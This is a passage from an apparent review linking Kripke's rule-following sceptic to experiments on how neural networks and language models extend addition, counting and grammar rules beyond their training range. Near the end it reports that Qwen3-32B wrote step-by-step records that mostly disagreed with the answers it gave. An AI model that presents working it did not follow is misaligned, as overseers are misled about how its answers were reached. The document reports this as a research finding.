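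Networks built specifically for addition do better than these fine-tuned models. Lee (2025), in *Position as Probability*, reports that networks have reached 99 per cent accuracy on 100-digit sums with schemes that mark which digits belong together. Lee objects that people design this alignment by hand and that performance collapses when the layout changes. According to Papazov and colleagues, transformers with such formatting and position schemes generalise to two to seven times the training length, with success defined as at least 95 per cent exact match. Larger networks do not reliably generalise to longer sums. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), a network with 5 million parameters, trained on up to 40 digits, scored 80 per cent at 100 digits and beat one with 268 million.

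Training on related tasks can also extend the range. In *Extrapolation by Association*, networks were trained on addition only up to 16 digits, but on two parts of addition, marking where carries occur and adding each column without carrying, up to 32 digits. Networks trained on addition alone failed soon after 16 digits. In the best runs, networks also trained on the two longer tasks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, though accuracy stayed low beyond that. Transfer was strongest when the two training lengths differed by no more than a factor of two.

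Nevermann and Gros point out that a longer input presents a network with both unfamiliar positions and a longer task, so either could explain a failure. In a control experiment, the longer companion task was to copy the first of the two numbers. This gave the network practice with longer inputs, but addition still did not transfer, so unfamiliar positions cannot be the whole explanation. Ordinary text can apparently serve as a companion task too. When the researchers fine-tuned successive versions of a small language model on sums, the versions with more training on text extrapolated further.

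Kuo and colleagues trained a looped transformer, which requires choosing how many times to repeat its block of operations before comparing the output with the correct answer. If this number always equals the number of digits, the network can come to depend on the match and make errors when the two numbers differ. Kuo and colleagues address this with learned stopping, in which a small added component assigns a probability to each possible stopping point. Training samples one of these points and corrects the network only there. Stopping points that led to a low loss become more likely.

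After training on addition with fewer than 20 binary digits, these networks produced the correct sum at some repetition in 45.0 per cent of tests between 20 and 60 digits. That figure relies on a tester who knew the answer to choose when to stop. When the networks used a learned rule to stop on their own, they scored 39.2 per cent, and when the number of repetitions equalled the number of digits, they scored 22.1 per cent. Even with the tester's help, average accuracy stayed above 90 per cent only up to 30 digits.

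The largest gains have come from networks that carry a small internal state from one step to the next, as a person carries a 1 from column to column. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a standard transformer trained on sums of 10 to 40 digits got no 100-digit sums right, while a network with an added component to track such a state was perfect up to 1,000 digits. Papazov and colleagues combined a small network of this kind with an external grid where it could read, write and move one square at a time. For training, 25 step-by-step records were enough for binary sums and 250 for decimal sums. Successful networks then added two 5,000-digit numbers made up only of 9s, getting all 50,070,010 actions right. Standard recurrent networks, which read symbols one at a time and update an internal state, did equally well on binary sums in the same setup.

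These networks were trained on records of every symbol written and every move, which gave them much more to learn from than question-and-answer pairs. Such records help some designs more than others. Barman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of up to 40 numbers to judge whether all the numbers so far were positive. When the training included the intermediate steps, performance still collapsed, but at longer sequences.

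### Differences between training runs

Two networks can have the same design and training data and still give different answers beyond the training range. *Extrapolation by Association* reports five runs of each experiment, which used identical data and differed only in their random initial parameters. All of the runs learned the short sums, but only some added well between 17 and 32 digits. Accuracy at these lengths also rose and fell during training, while accuracy on short sums remained steady. Stopping training a little earlier or later could therefore have led to a different conclusion about the same network.

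Kuo and colleagues ran their addition experiment 32 times for each way of stopping. When the network stopped after as many repetitions as there were digits, the average score beyond the training range was 22.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points between runs. The variation persisted when they held either the starting values or the order of the examples fixed. Letting the network learn when to stop reduced the standard deviation to 2.7 points. On a sequence-copying task, learned stopping also made the runs more alike, but it lowered the average score from 68.7 to 43.2 per cent. Similar scores across runs therefore do not guarantee that the networks have learned the intended rule, because they may all have learned the same inferior method.

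This variation matters when describing a network's inductive bias, because in many experiments chance plays a large part in which of the functions that fit the examples the network learns. A single run, whether it succeeds or collapses, is weak evidence about what networks of that design tend to learn. Barman and colleagues' averages over three runs are only somewhat stronger evidence.

### Counting

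Counting looks easier than addition because it repeats only one operation. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), Yingshan Chang and Yonatan Bisk trained several types of network to count and tested them on longer counts than those in training. Traditional recurrent networks extended the count easily. Transformers could do so only with suitable position markers, and newer recurrent designs, adapted for faster training, mostly did worse than the traditional ones.

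A recurrent network that passes such a test may still be unable to count without limit. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes the internal state of recurrent networks, including LSTMs (a widely used type with gates that control what the state retains), as a graded quantity that drifts as the sequence gets longer. Suppose a network tracks the count with a quantity that should grow by 1 at each step but grows by 1.01. After 20 steps the error is 0.2, which rounding removes. After 100 steps the error is 1, and the network gives the wrong number. A test that ends at 40 would not detect the problem. Chang and Bisk's results are compatible with this account if the drift was too small to matter at the lengths they tested.

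Some newer designs have a more basic limitation. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* cites proofs that certain linear recurrent networks cannot count modulo any number, that is, in a repeating cycle like a clock's. The simplest cycle is odd and even. A linear network can track it by multiplying a stored 1 by −1 at each step, which gives −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on. The networks covered by the proofs can multiply only by zero or positive factors, so the stored number can grow, shrink or stay the same but cannot alternate between 1 and −1.

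Kuo and colleagues tested looped transformers on strings of brackets such as (()()), a task that depends on keeping count of open brackets. Again they trained on lengths below 20 and tested from 20 to 60. With learned stopping and no help from the tester, the networks scored 93.2 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent for addition. When the number of repetitions equalled the length of the string, the 18 runs had a standard deviation of 33.3 percentage points, so some must have extended the count well and others very badly.

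None of these tests requires a network to produce new number words, and neither did the counting experiment by Zhou and colleagues described above. A child who counts to 20 and then goes on to 21, 22 and 23 has also learned a second rule for how number names continue. A network could fail at that rule while still counting correctly.

### What the wrong answers look like

Quus gives 5 for every sum beyond its limit. If networks computed a function of that sort, their wrong answers would follow a pattern simple enough to state in a line, and in one experiment they did. Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on sums of numbers with up to three digits, padded with zeros to five places. Asked for 1,349 + 2,705, the networks answered 1,054, which is 349 + 705. The researchers then compared the outputs with a simple alternative rule:

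x ⊕ y = (x mod 1000) + (y mod 1000)

Here x mod 1000 is the remainder when x is divided by 1,000, which is the number formed by its last three digits. The rule matched the network's answers for all 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000. It equals addition when both numbers are below 1,000 and differs from it otherwise, so it is the kind of alternative rule that Kripke's sceptic describes.

The networks came to ignore the thousands digit because that place always held a padding zero in training, so the examples contained no information about the effect of any other digit there. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by changing which place was always zero. When every training number ended in 0, the networks later treated any last digit as 0, so that 349 + 705 would come out as 1,040. Larger networks and more training data led to the same pattern. The networks drop the leading digits of the inputs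 but do not cut the answers to the trained length, since 1,054 has four digits.

Shintani studied an even smaller transformer and found several faults in succession. He trained it on all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers, which include all 200 single-column steps discussed above with Warren's account of dispositions. The network answered 92 per cent of these sums correctly. When he wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero, as in 049 + 007 = 0056, it scored less than 0.1 per cent. Simplified versions of several position schemes did not help. Training on both layouts raised the score to 44 per cent, but the network still failed every genuine three-digit sum that did not produce a thousands digit, and it correctly answered fewer than one in a hundred of those that did.

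This second failure occurred because the network had learned a different meaning for the hundreds digit. In sums of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if there is a carry and 0 otherwise. The network applied this pattern to larger sums such as 241 + 320, where it strongly preferred the digit that signals a carry to the correct 5. Training on extra examples aimed at this mistake reversed the preference, but training on the same number of ordinary examples did not. After further targeted training, a somewhat larger network scored 82 per cent on the hardest sums, and most of its remaining errors were in the tens digit.

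These results bear on Warren's proposal that a speaker means plus if she is disposed to take each single-column step and to repeat the procedure in the next column. The two abilities seem to go together in people, who see that the hundreds column works like the tens column. Shintani's network had examples of all the steps and performed them fairly well in the columns where it had practised them, but it showed almost no ability to repeat them in a new column.

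In other experiments the errors are more scattered. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that wrong answers to 20-digit sums usually had only a few wrong digits, most often the leading ones. Almost all of these sums involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* found that errors at 100 digits were spread evenly over the answer. Outside two runs that had failed almost completely, over 90 per cent of the errors were single wrong digits. It is simpler to describe the networks as adding with occasional slips than to define a function that gives all these answers, because the definition would be nearly as long as a list of them.

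Large language models make errors of both kinds. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several models released in 2025, whose training ranges are unknown, and found that all did poorly on long sums. Two classes of error together made up 87.9 per cent of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one class, misalignment, the model shifts one number by a place or more, as if 372 + 158 were 372 + 1580. These errors often recur at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, perhaps because some models process several digits as one token. If a token holds three digits, a 15-digit number fills five tokens exactly, but a 16-digit number leaves one digit over.

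The other class is wrong carries in columns whose digits add up to 9 or 10, where the decision whether to carry is closest. These errors largely fit a model in which each such column goes wrong independently with the same probability p, so a sum with k such columns comes out right with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. About one column in five is like this. If p is 2 per cent, the network will get about 82 per cent of 50-digit sums right and about 38 per cent of 250-digit sums. Accuracy falls steadily with length even though each step remains equally reliable, much as we would expect of a careful person who sometimes makes mistakes.

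*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* argues that a child who understands addition does not occasionally make 2 + 2 equal 5, and that a model which makes such errors has completely failed to understand it. This may be fair for 2 + 2, but it is too strict for a 50-digit sum with one wrong carry. It would also imply that Smith and Jones in the philosophers' examples do not understand addition if they make any mistake, whereas Kripke's error problem arises because people who mean plus do make mistakes.

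Failure does not always begin at a certain length. Only a few of the Neural GPU's training runs produced models that could add random 2,000-digit numbers, and according to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), every trained model failed on some highly regular inputs of just a few digits.

### Whether the collapse confirms the sceptic's argument

Barman and colleagues introduce Kripke's argument as one about what justifies continuing in one way rather than another. It predicts the collapse they measured only if we add an assumption about the network's inductive bias.

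Their formal result on learning in the limit assumes a learner that assigns about equal probability to all cases outside the training range. A network with no preference between digits beyond that range would guess, and its exact-match score would fall almost to zero. The networks of Xu and colleagues scored zero without guessing, because they followed one wrong rule on 100 million pairs. They therefore had a very strong bias towards a particular continuation, and they failed because that continuation was not addition.

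By contrast, Papazov and colleagues found that networks can extrapolate addition correctly even when their training records also fit a quus-like rule. They hand-built a small machine that reproduces every record of binary sums with at most three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It is only slightly more complicated than the correct machine, with 14 internal states against 11. Some of the trained networks were large enough to compute this rival rule, and nothing in the training records ruled it out, just as Kripke's sceptic says finite examples always leave the choice of rule open. Yet five of the six training set-ups that used networks this large produced one that added correctly up to 5,000 digits.

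Barman and colleagues also argue that the partial success of position markers "supports rather than weakens" their diagnosis, since the markers add something that the examples lack. This is a fair explanation of why the markers help, but if both collapse and improvement support the diagnosis, the scores cannot confirm it. The collapse does count against the assumption that a network with high accuracy within its training range has probably learned to add.

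The design is more useful for questions about particular rules. Researchers can use it to exclude rules that don't match the network's answers, and they can find out what a failure depends on by varying one thing at a time, as in the copying control and Shintani's two layouts. Identifying the rule behind the wrong answers is harder, because someone has to think of a candidate and then check it. Xu and colleagues could check their candidate completely on four-digit numbers, but at 20 digits any check can cover only a tiny fraction of the pairs.

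## Experiments whose training examples fit two rules

Xu and colleagues identified the rule their networks followed only after seeing the networks' wrong answers. An experimenter can instead choose two rules before training, train the network only on examples where the rules agree, and test it on inputs where they differ. Suppose a network is trained only on sums in which both numbers are below 57. If it then answers 125 to 68 + 57, it has continued with plus, and if it answers 5, it has continued with quus. An answer of 124 fits neither rule.

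An experimenter who names the alternative rule in advance can tell whether a model has adopted that rule or merely failed. The exact-match scores of Barman and colleagues cannot distinguish the two. The experimenter can also keep the test inputs as short as the training examples, so that unfamiliar length cannot explain the result.

### Word order or sentence structure

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" Two rules give this result. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "do" or "does") to the front. The structural rule, which English uses, moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results when the subject contains a clause, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The structural rule gives "Do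 your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the word-order rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

The training set contained no questions of this kind, but it did include such statements, because the networks were also trained to copy some sentences unchanged. The test sentences were therefore of a type that had appeared in training.

In another task, the networks changed past-tense sentences to the present. "My yak swam" becomes "My yak swims" whether the verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun before it. For "My zebra by the yaks swam", agreement with the subject gives "swims" and agreement with the nearest noun gives "swim".

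Most networks made too many unrelated mistakes to produce a whole question correctly, so McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, which is enough to tell the rules apart. The table gives some of their results, each the median of 100 training runs. GRUs, like LSTMs, are recurrent networks with gates, and some of the networks also used attention.

| Network | Questions: structural rule | Tense: agreement with subject |
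|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention, brackets marking the structure | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped network, correct sentence trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-shaped network, same tree shape for every sentence | 5% | 7% |

Features with no obvious connection to grammar affected which rule a network extended. One was whether the numbers in its internal state could grow without limit, as they can in an LSTM but not in a GRU. McCoy and colleagues suspected that unbounded numbers make it easier to count words, and therefore to find the first auxiliary. When they bounded the state of an LSTM that used position-based attention, its score for the structural rule rose from 5 to 43 per cent. When they removed the bound from a GRU with the same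 kind of attention, its score fell from 78 to 54 per cent.

A result from a single task can be misleading. A GRU followed the structural rule in 78 per cent of questions, which suggested a bias towards sentence structure, but in the tense task it never made the verb agree with the subject. Only the tree-shaped network, which combines words in the order given by a diagram of the sentence, preferred the structural rule on both tasks, and it needed the correct diagrams to do so.

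McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the networks could learn the rule they had not followed earlier. They retrained ordinary and tree-shaped GRUs on questions that fitted only one of the two rules. Both kinds learned whichever rule the questions fitted and got the first word right every time. The earlier results therefore reflect the networks' inductive bias, which clear examples could override. Length tests rarely include such a control.

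### Training time, data and chance

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers, like recurrent networks, extended the word-order rule. Earlier researchers had stopped training once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off, but Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) continued for 300,000 steps in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. Average accuracy on the new sentences rose to 80 per cent on tasks where earlier work had reported less than 20 per cent, and several runs were almost perfect. Transformers of intermediate depth did best, and very shallow or very deep ones usually failed. The earlier result therefore depended on when training stopped and on the use of networks of an unsuitable depth.

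The choice of rule also depends on training examples that aren't questions. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied only the statements that a transformer had to copy, and trained it 50 times on each version. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". All 50 runs failed to learn the structural rule for questions when the copying task had no such statements, but the runs strongly favoured that rule when it had only such statements. Predicting the verb in these statements requires keeping track of a subject several words back. A network that has learned to do this can use it for questions too, even though copying a sentence doesn't show which auxiliary to move in a question.

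The speaker in Kripke's sceptical case has counted, measured and shared things out, as well as added small numbers. Such experience does not refute the sceptic, but it can determine how a learner continues a series that is ambiguous on its own, so it matters for predicting what the learner will do.

Chance also affects which rule a network follows. McCoy and colleagues' simple recurrent networks with attention by content followed the structural rule between 17 and 90 per cent of the time, depending only on the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, every run whose behaviour on new questions remained steady during training ended at either 100 or 0 per cent. Other runs kept switching between the rules, even though their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. When the training data included a mixture of statements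 to copy, the steady runs split into two groups, one for each rule. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which reports on 80 networks trained for each setting of the same task, also describes the results as having two peaks. An average of 50 per cent may therefore not match the behaviour of any individual network.

### Prompts that break one rule

In the experiments on sentences, each new input has one answer under each rule. By contrast, in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained networks on strings that obeyed two rules at once, then gave them the beginning of a string that already broke one of the rules. They call it rule extrapolation when the network's continuation still obeys the other rule.

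One of their languages consists of strings such as aabb and aaabbb. These contain equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come before the b's. Suppose the prompt is bbaab. Nothing the network adds can repair the order, but the prompt has two a's and three b's, so the network can still equalise the numbers by adding one a and ending the string:

bbaab → bbaaba

Adding aab would also work, giving four of each letter. If the network stops immediately or adds only a b, the numbers remain unequal. In training, no a ever followed a b, so a network that completes this string correctly has to write an a where it has never seen one.

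Mészáros and colleagues tested six languages on five kinds of network: a transformer, an LSTM, a simple linear model, an extended LSTM called xLSTM, and Mamba, a newer design that, like the LSTM, updates an internal state as it reads. The table shows how often the continuation obeyed the rule it could still obey. Chance is the score of a model that gives every symbol the same probability.

| Valid string | Rule tested | Rule broken by the prompt | Chance | Linear | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
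|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baba | even number of a's | starts with b | 50.0% | 50.0% | 86.2% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 44.5% |
| bbaa | even number of a's | b's before a's | 50.0% | 51.3% | 100% | 100% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| aabb | as many a's as b's | a's before b's | 15.4% | 27.5% | 37.6% | 43.8% | 29.6% | 65.7% |
| ([]) | square brackets paired and nested | round brackets paired and nested | 12.7% | 0% | 54.3% | 68.9% | 64.4% | 98.0% |
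| aabbcc | as many a's as b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3% | 0% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| ([)] | square brackets paired | round brackets paired | 12.7% | 0% | 100% | 76.7% | 68.4% | 98.0% |

Mészáros and colleagues averaged the highest accuracy reached in each of five runs, so these figures show the networks at their best. The table's ranking also depends on choosing the most probable symbol at each step. When the researchers instead drew symbols at random according to the network's probabilities, the LSTM did best overall.

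The transformer's low scores in the first two rows are not evidence about extrapolation. Even when the prompt broke no rule, it produced an even number of a's only 39.3 per cent of the time in the first language and 15.8 per cent in the second, so it had not learned the rule to begin with. The third language is more informative. All the networks except the linear model obeyed both rules perfectly on prompts that broke neither, yet they differed widely once the order was wrong. The transformer kept the numbers equal about two times in three, and Mamba less than one time in three. (Fourteen people in a small pilot study managed it 41.5 per cent of the time.)

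A low score here does not mean that the network made a mistake, because the trainer wanted strings like aabb and no continuation can turn bbaab into one. A network that ends the string at once may have learned the two requirements as a single pattern, such as "write some a's, then the same number of b's", which cannot apply to a string that starts with b. Mészáros and colleagues regard rule extrapolation as desirable but acknowledge that it needs a justification. They suggest one based on a preference for simple explanations, similar to the Solomonoff prior.

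They also tracked one transformer as it trained on the third language. At first it favoured strings with the a's before the b's, however many there were of each. Only later did it favour strings that also had equal numbers of a's and b's. For a time, its preferences fitted only the ordering rule, although every training example obeyed both rules.

### Number sequences with more than one continuation

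Nobody can rerun the training of a large commercial language model with different examples, but a tester can put an ambiguous series in the prompt. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, used sequences such as 7, 11, 15. The rule 4x + 3, starting at x = 1, continues with 19. Another rule takes 3x and 3 in binary and writes a 1 wherever either number has one. Starting at x = 2, it gives:

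- 6 is 0110 and 3 is 0011, which gives 0111, or 7.
- 9 is 1001, which gives 1011, or 11.
- 12 is 1100, which gives 1111, or 15.
- 15 is 1111, which gives 1111, or 15 again.

The rules agree for three terms and then diverge. Like quus, the binary rule at first looks like ordinary addition of a fixed amount, but its definition doesn't include a limit as quus's does.

Bartsch and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a list of the permitted kinds of rule. They asked for the next number in a sequence in one conversation and for the rule in another. They counted the two answers as consistent if the stated rule produced the whole sequence, including the model's own next number. The answers were consistent 66.9 per cent of the time for text-davinci-003, 74.7 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 82.2 per cent for GPT-4. If the models had chosen independently among valid answers, the rates would have been between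 8.5 and 15.2 per cent.

This is good evidence that the same preferences influence both answers, but not that the stated rule guided the continuation, because the model had not stated the rule in the conversation where it continued the sequence. A model that usually favours steady steps would choose 19 in one conversation and 4x + 3 in the other without either answer depending on the other. Instructions to choose at random among the possible rules barely changed how often the answers matched, so the preference is hard to shift.

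A model can answer consistently without having excluded the other rule. Bartsch and colleagues could read output probabilities only for text-davinci-003, which almost always assigned a higher probability to the valid continuations it had not chosen than to any invalid one. The same model can therefore continue the same series in different ways if it is set to pick among likely answers, as chatbots commonly are. The models also misestimated how often their own answers matched. GPT-4's estimate was too low, and those of the two older models were too high.

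Newer models can be more uniform in their answers. In one task from *CogGym* (2026), models and people judge whether an unknown program that has produced 15, 39 and 35 is likely to produce 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, reasoning that all the numbers are odd, but only two of 11 people agreed. This shows that a model can settle on one short rule when three examples fit many others. The researchers selected the case because models and people disagreed so sharply, so it can't be used to estimate how often they disagree.

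### Rules with a threshold

The most direct quus experiment would fine-tune a language model on sums below a limit, then compare its answers above the limit with both the true sum and 5. Recent work has covered parts of this experiment. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning on altered addition, where the answer is 18 too high if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 too high otherwise. Under this rule, 30 + 20 is 68, but 20 + 30 is 59. The rule depends on the order of the numbers, not their size, and the examples are not meant to leave it ambiguous.

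However, its scoring method would suit a quus experiment. For each new problem, the tester subtracts the true sum from the model's answer. A difference of 0 means the model has gone back to ordinary addition. If the difference is 9 where it should be 18, the model has learned both amounts but not when to use each. The tester can use problems with two equal numbers, such as 25 + 25, to check whether the model has learned "larger than" instead of "at least as large as".

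*Test, then Route* (2026) uses a real threshold but states it in the prompt. The model must write "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, and is also given eight examples. This can show whether a model can carry out a threshold rule, but not whether it would infer one from examples that also fit a simpler rule.

Researchers could apply a similar analysis to existing results. For a model trained on sums of up to 20 digits, they would only need to count how many of its longer answers match a version of quus that changes at 21 digits. If a pretrained model extends plus, however, it may be because its pretraining text contained longer sums. Small networks trained from scratch avoid this problem. The closest case so far is the experiment by Papazov and colleagues, whose networks mostly extended addition rather than the quus-like alternative.

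### Rules that nobody named

Sorting a model's answers by which of two rules they fit can hide a third rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules, one that requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and one that also requires proper nesting. The test strings, such as `)(`, had equal numbers but were not properly nested. A network that only counts brackets should accept these strings, while one that checks nesting should reject them.

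All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, and most followed one of the two rules on new ones. One-layer networks never learned nesting, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule. A training setting that keeps parameters small pushed two-layer networks towards nesting but three-layer networks towards counting, so which rule is simpler seems to depend on a network's depth.

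Some one-layer networks formed a third group. They apparently looked only at the first bracket, accepting a string if it was an opening bracket and rejecting the string otherwise. They could not have used this rule on the training strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those they had to reject. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks later suppressed it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

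The same answers also fit a single rule that accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and begins with an opening one. Every training example fits this rule too, so the experiment had at least three candidate rules from the start. We cannot tell from the outputs whether the networks apply this rule throughout or switch methods on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues noticed this group of networks because they compared the networks' answers string by string. If they had measured only how often the answers agreed with the nesting rule, these networks would have seemed to follow no rule consistently.

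The tense task had a similar gap. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) points out that the subject is always the first noun in the sentences of McCoy and colleagues. A network could therefore write "My zebra by the yaks swims" by making the verb agree with the first noun, without using the sentence's structure. A sentence such as "By the yaks my zebra swims" would distinguish these two rules, but it would not rule out others, such as one that follows structure in sentences of up to thirty words and word order in longer ones.

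For these reasons, Barman and colleagues object to tests that fix a rule in advance. But a two-rule test can still show that a network isn't following a particular rule in the cases the test covers. For example, a network that begins its question about the zebras with "Do" has not moved the first auxiliary, whatever rule it is following.

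## Tests of large language models on rules they can state

Small networks trained only on sums cannot describe the rule they have learned, but a large language model can describe column addition step by step because its training text contained explanations as well as examples. A tester can therefore compare the model's description with what it does. People's descriptions of a rule can also differ from what they do, since someone who can state a rule still has to apply it to each new case, and Boghossian's regress begins at that step.

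### Longer numbers, swapped numbers and new symbols

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve language models on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. They argued that a system that adds by columns should not become more accurate as the numbers get longer, should do as well on B + A as on A + B, and should still add correctly when letters stand for the digits. The models failed all three tests, and Yan, Lu and colleagues concluded that the models match familiar patterns instead of applying the rule. Newer models have since replaced these twelve, and the three tests differ in how well they support the conclusion.

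The length test is the weakest. Many models got worse at four to six digits and then better again at eight to ten, which wouldn't happen if they were following a procedure with occasional slips in each column. But the cause may be how a model receives the digits. *AI-rithmetic* found that GPT-5, which receives digits in groups of three, misaligned the columns less often when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Misalignment is a flaw, but it doesn't show what the model does with columns it has aligned correctly.

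For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the test that swaps the numbers in a sum mostly measures again how often the models make mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that got 83 per cent of sums right, answered A + B correctly and B + A wrongly for 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or 14.9 per cent. If its mistakes in the two orders were independent, we would expect 0.83 × 0.17, or 14.1 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the observed rate was 26.6 per cent and the expected rate was 24.6 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B provides better evidence that the order of the numbers affects the answer. It was asked for each sum ten times, and for 1,771 of the 50,000 pairs it was right every time in one order and wrong every time in the other, which nothing in column addition would explain.

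New symbols reduced accuracy the most, from 99.81 to 7.51 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 93.39 to 9.59 per cent for GPT-4o and from 98.92 to 16.14 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Fine-tuning on one notation did not transfer to the other. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums, it scored 97.17 per cent on them and zero on sums in letters. When they fine-tuned it on sums in letters, it scored 30.66 per cent on those and zero on ordinary sums.

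However, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could add numbers written in unfamiliar symbols. They gave each model a table of symbols for the digits, plus sign and equals sign, then a sum written in those symbols. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, GPT-4o got 94 per cent of the sums right and DeepSeek-V3 got all of them right. The numbers had only three to five digits, and the researchers accepted answers in ordinary digits, so a model could translate the sum and then add as usual. With 20-digit numbers, a model must translate dozens of symbols correctly before it can add. The low scores in the earlier test therefore do not show that these models could add only in familiar digits.

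De Leeuw and colleagues were mainly interested in symbols that already mean something. With a suitable table, "34825 + 6071 =" becomes "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct response is 40896, and a model that answers "Paris" has ignored the table. The researchers asked each of five sums ten times. Two of the models, o1 and DeepSeek r1, are reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering.

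| What the sum looks like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Random words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The paper's subtitle is "When Reasoning Models Can't Compute an Addition", but the reasoning model o1 did best. Its only failures were three cases out of 50 in the last row, where it answered the question instead of adding. GPT-4o and r1 have identical scores in four of the five rows, which may be a copying error, so the comparison between them is doubtful. The experiment shows that a model's habits can interfere with a rule it has just received, but it does not test whether a model extends a rule to larger cases. All four models are now out of date.

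*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a shortcut that models use in place of the rule they can state. A model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to choose the first digit before it has written down any carries. It chooses by looking one column ahead. In 147 + 291, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 13, so the tens carry 1 and the answer begins with 4. In 352 + 149, the hundreds add up to 4 and the tens to 9, so whether the answer begins with 4 or 5 depends on the ones, which the shortcut ignores.

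About one column in ten adds up to 9, so the shortcut gives the right answer to most short sums and to few very long ones. Unlike quus, which departs from addition at 57, this alternative rule has no cutoff. It already fails on some three-digit sums, and longer sums have more columns where it can fail.

### Giving the model the rule

Yan and colleagues found that stating the rule in the prompt often made models perform worse, although it should help if a model fails only because it has not retrieved the rule. They used another language model to judge whether each answer handled carries correctly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74 per cent on this measure without help, but averaged 45 per cent across three prompts that explained the principles of addition and gave examples. When the researchers asked it to explain its own method before adding, it scored 72 per cent. All the models in this comparison were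 small, with 7 to 11 billion parameters.

Barman and colleagues found that a small model could carry out almost every step of a stated rule separately, but usually failed when asked for only the final result. They gave Llama-3.1-8B numbered instructions that combined up to five operations, such as adding, doubling and squaring. The model got 99.6 per cent of the steps right when the researchers tested them separately, but only 27.5 per cent of the final results. When the researchers gave it the same instructions and asked it to write down each intermediate result, it was right 97.2 per cent of the time.

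Writing down the steps helps less when there are many of them. In another test, Barman and colleagues gave models a recursive rule for column addition. The rule keeps a record of the two remaining numbers, the carry and the part of the answer found so far. Each round adds the last digits and the carry, puts the new digit in front of the answer and removes the last digits from both numbers. For 95 + 17, the record changes as follows:

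- 95 and 17 remain, the carry is 0 and the answer is empty.
- 9 and 1 remain, the carry is 1 and the answer so far is 2.
- Nothing remains, the carry is 1 and the answer so far is 12.
- The last carry goes in front, which gives 112.

Adding longer numbers only requires the model to repeat the same steps more times. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of sums right at 5 digits and 39 per cent at 35. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to zero over the same range. At 5 digits, Qwen3-32B recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of the 90 sums it got right.

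In its records, Qwen3-32B removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of rounds over all lengths. It got the carry right only 49.4 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the same value, and the new digit of the answer right in only 14.2 per cent of rounds. For 55900 + 40560, it put a 0 in front of the answer in every round and ended with a record that gives 100000, but then wrote the correct answer, 96460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums agreed with the final record.

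The model evidently got most of these answers without following the steps it wrote down. The prompt still helped with long sums. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B scored 39 per cent with the recursive rule, 26 per cent when asked only for the answer, and 14 per cent when asked for ordinary step-by-step working. Perhaps copying out the shortened numbers helped it match up the columns, even though the arithmetic beside them was wrong. The researchers had switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the test does not show how well even this model could follow the rule at its best.

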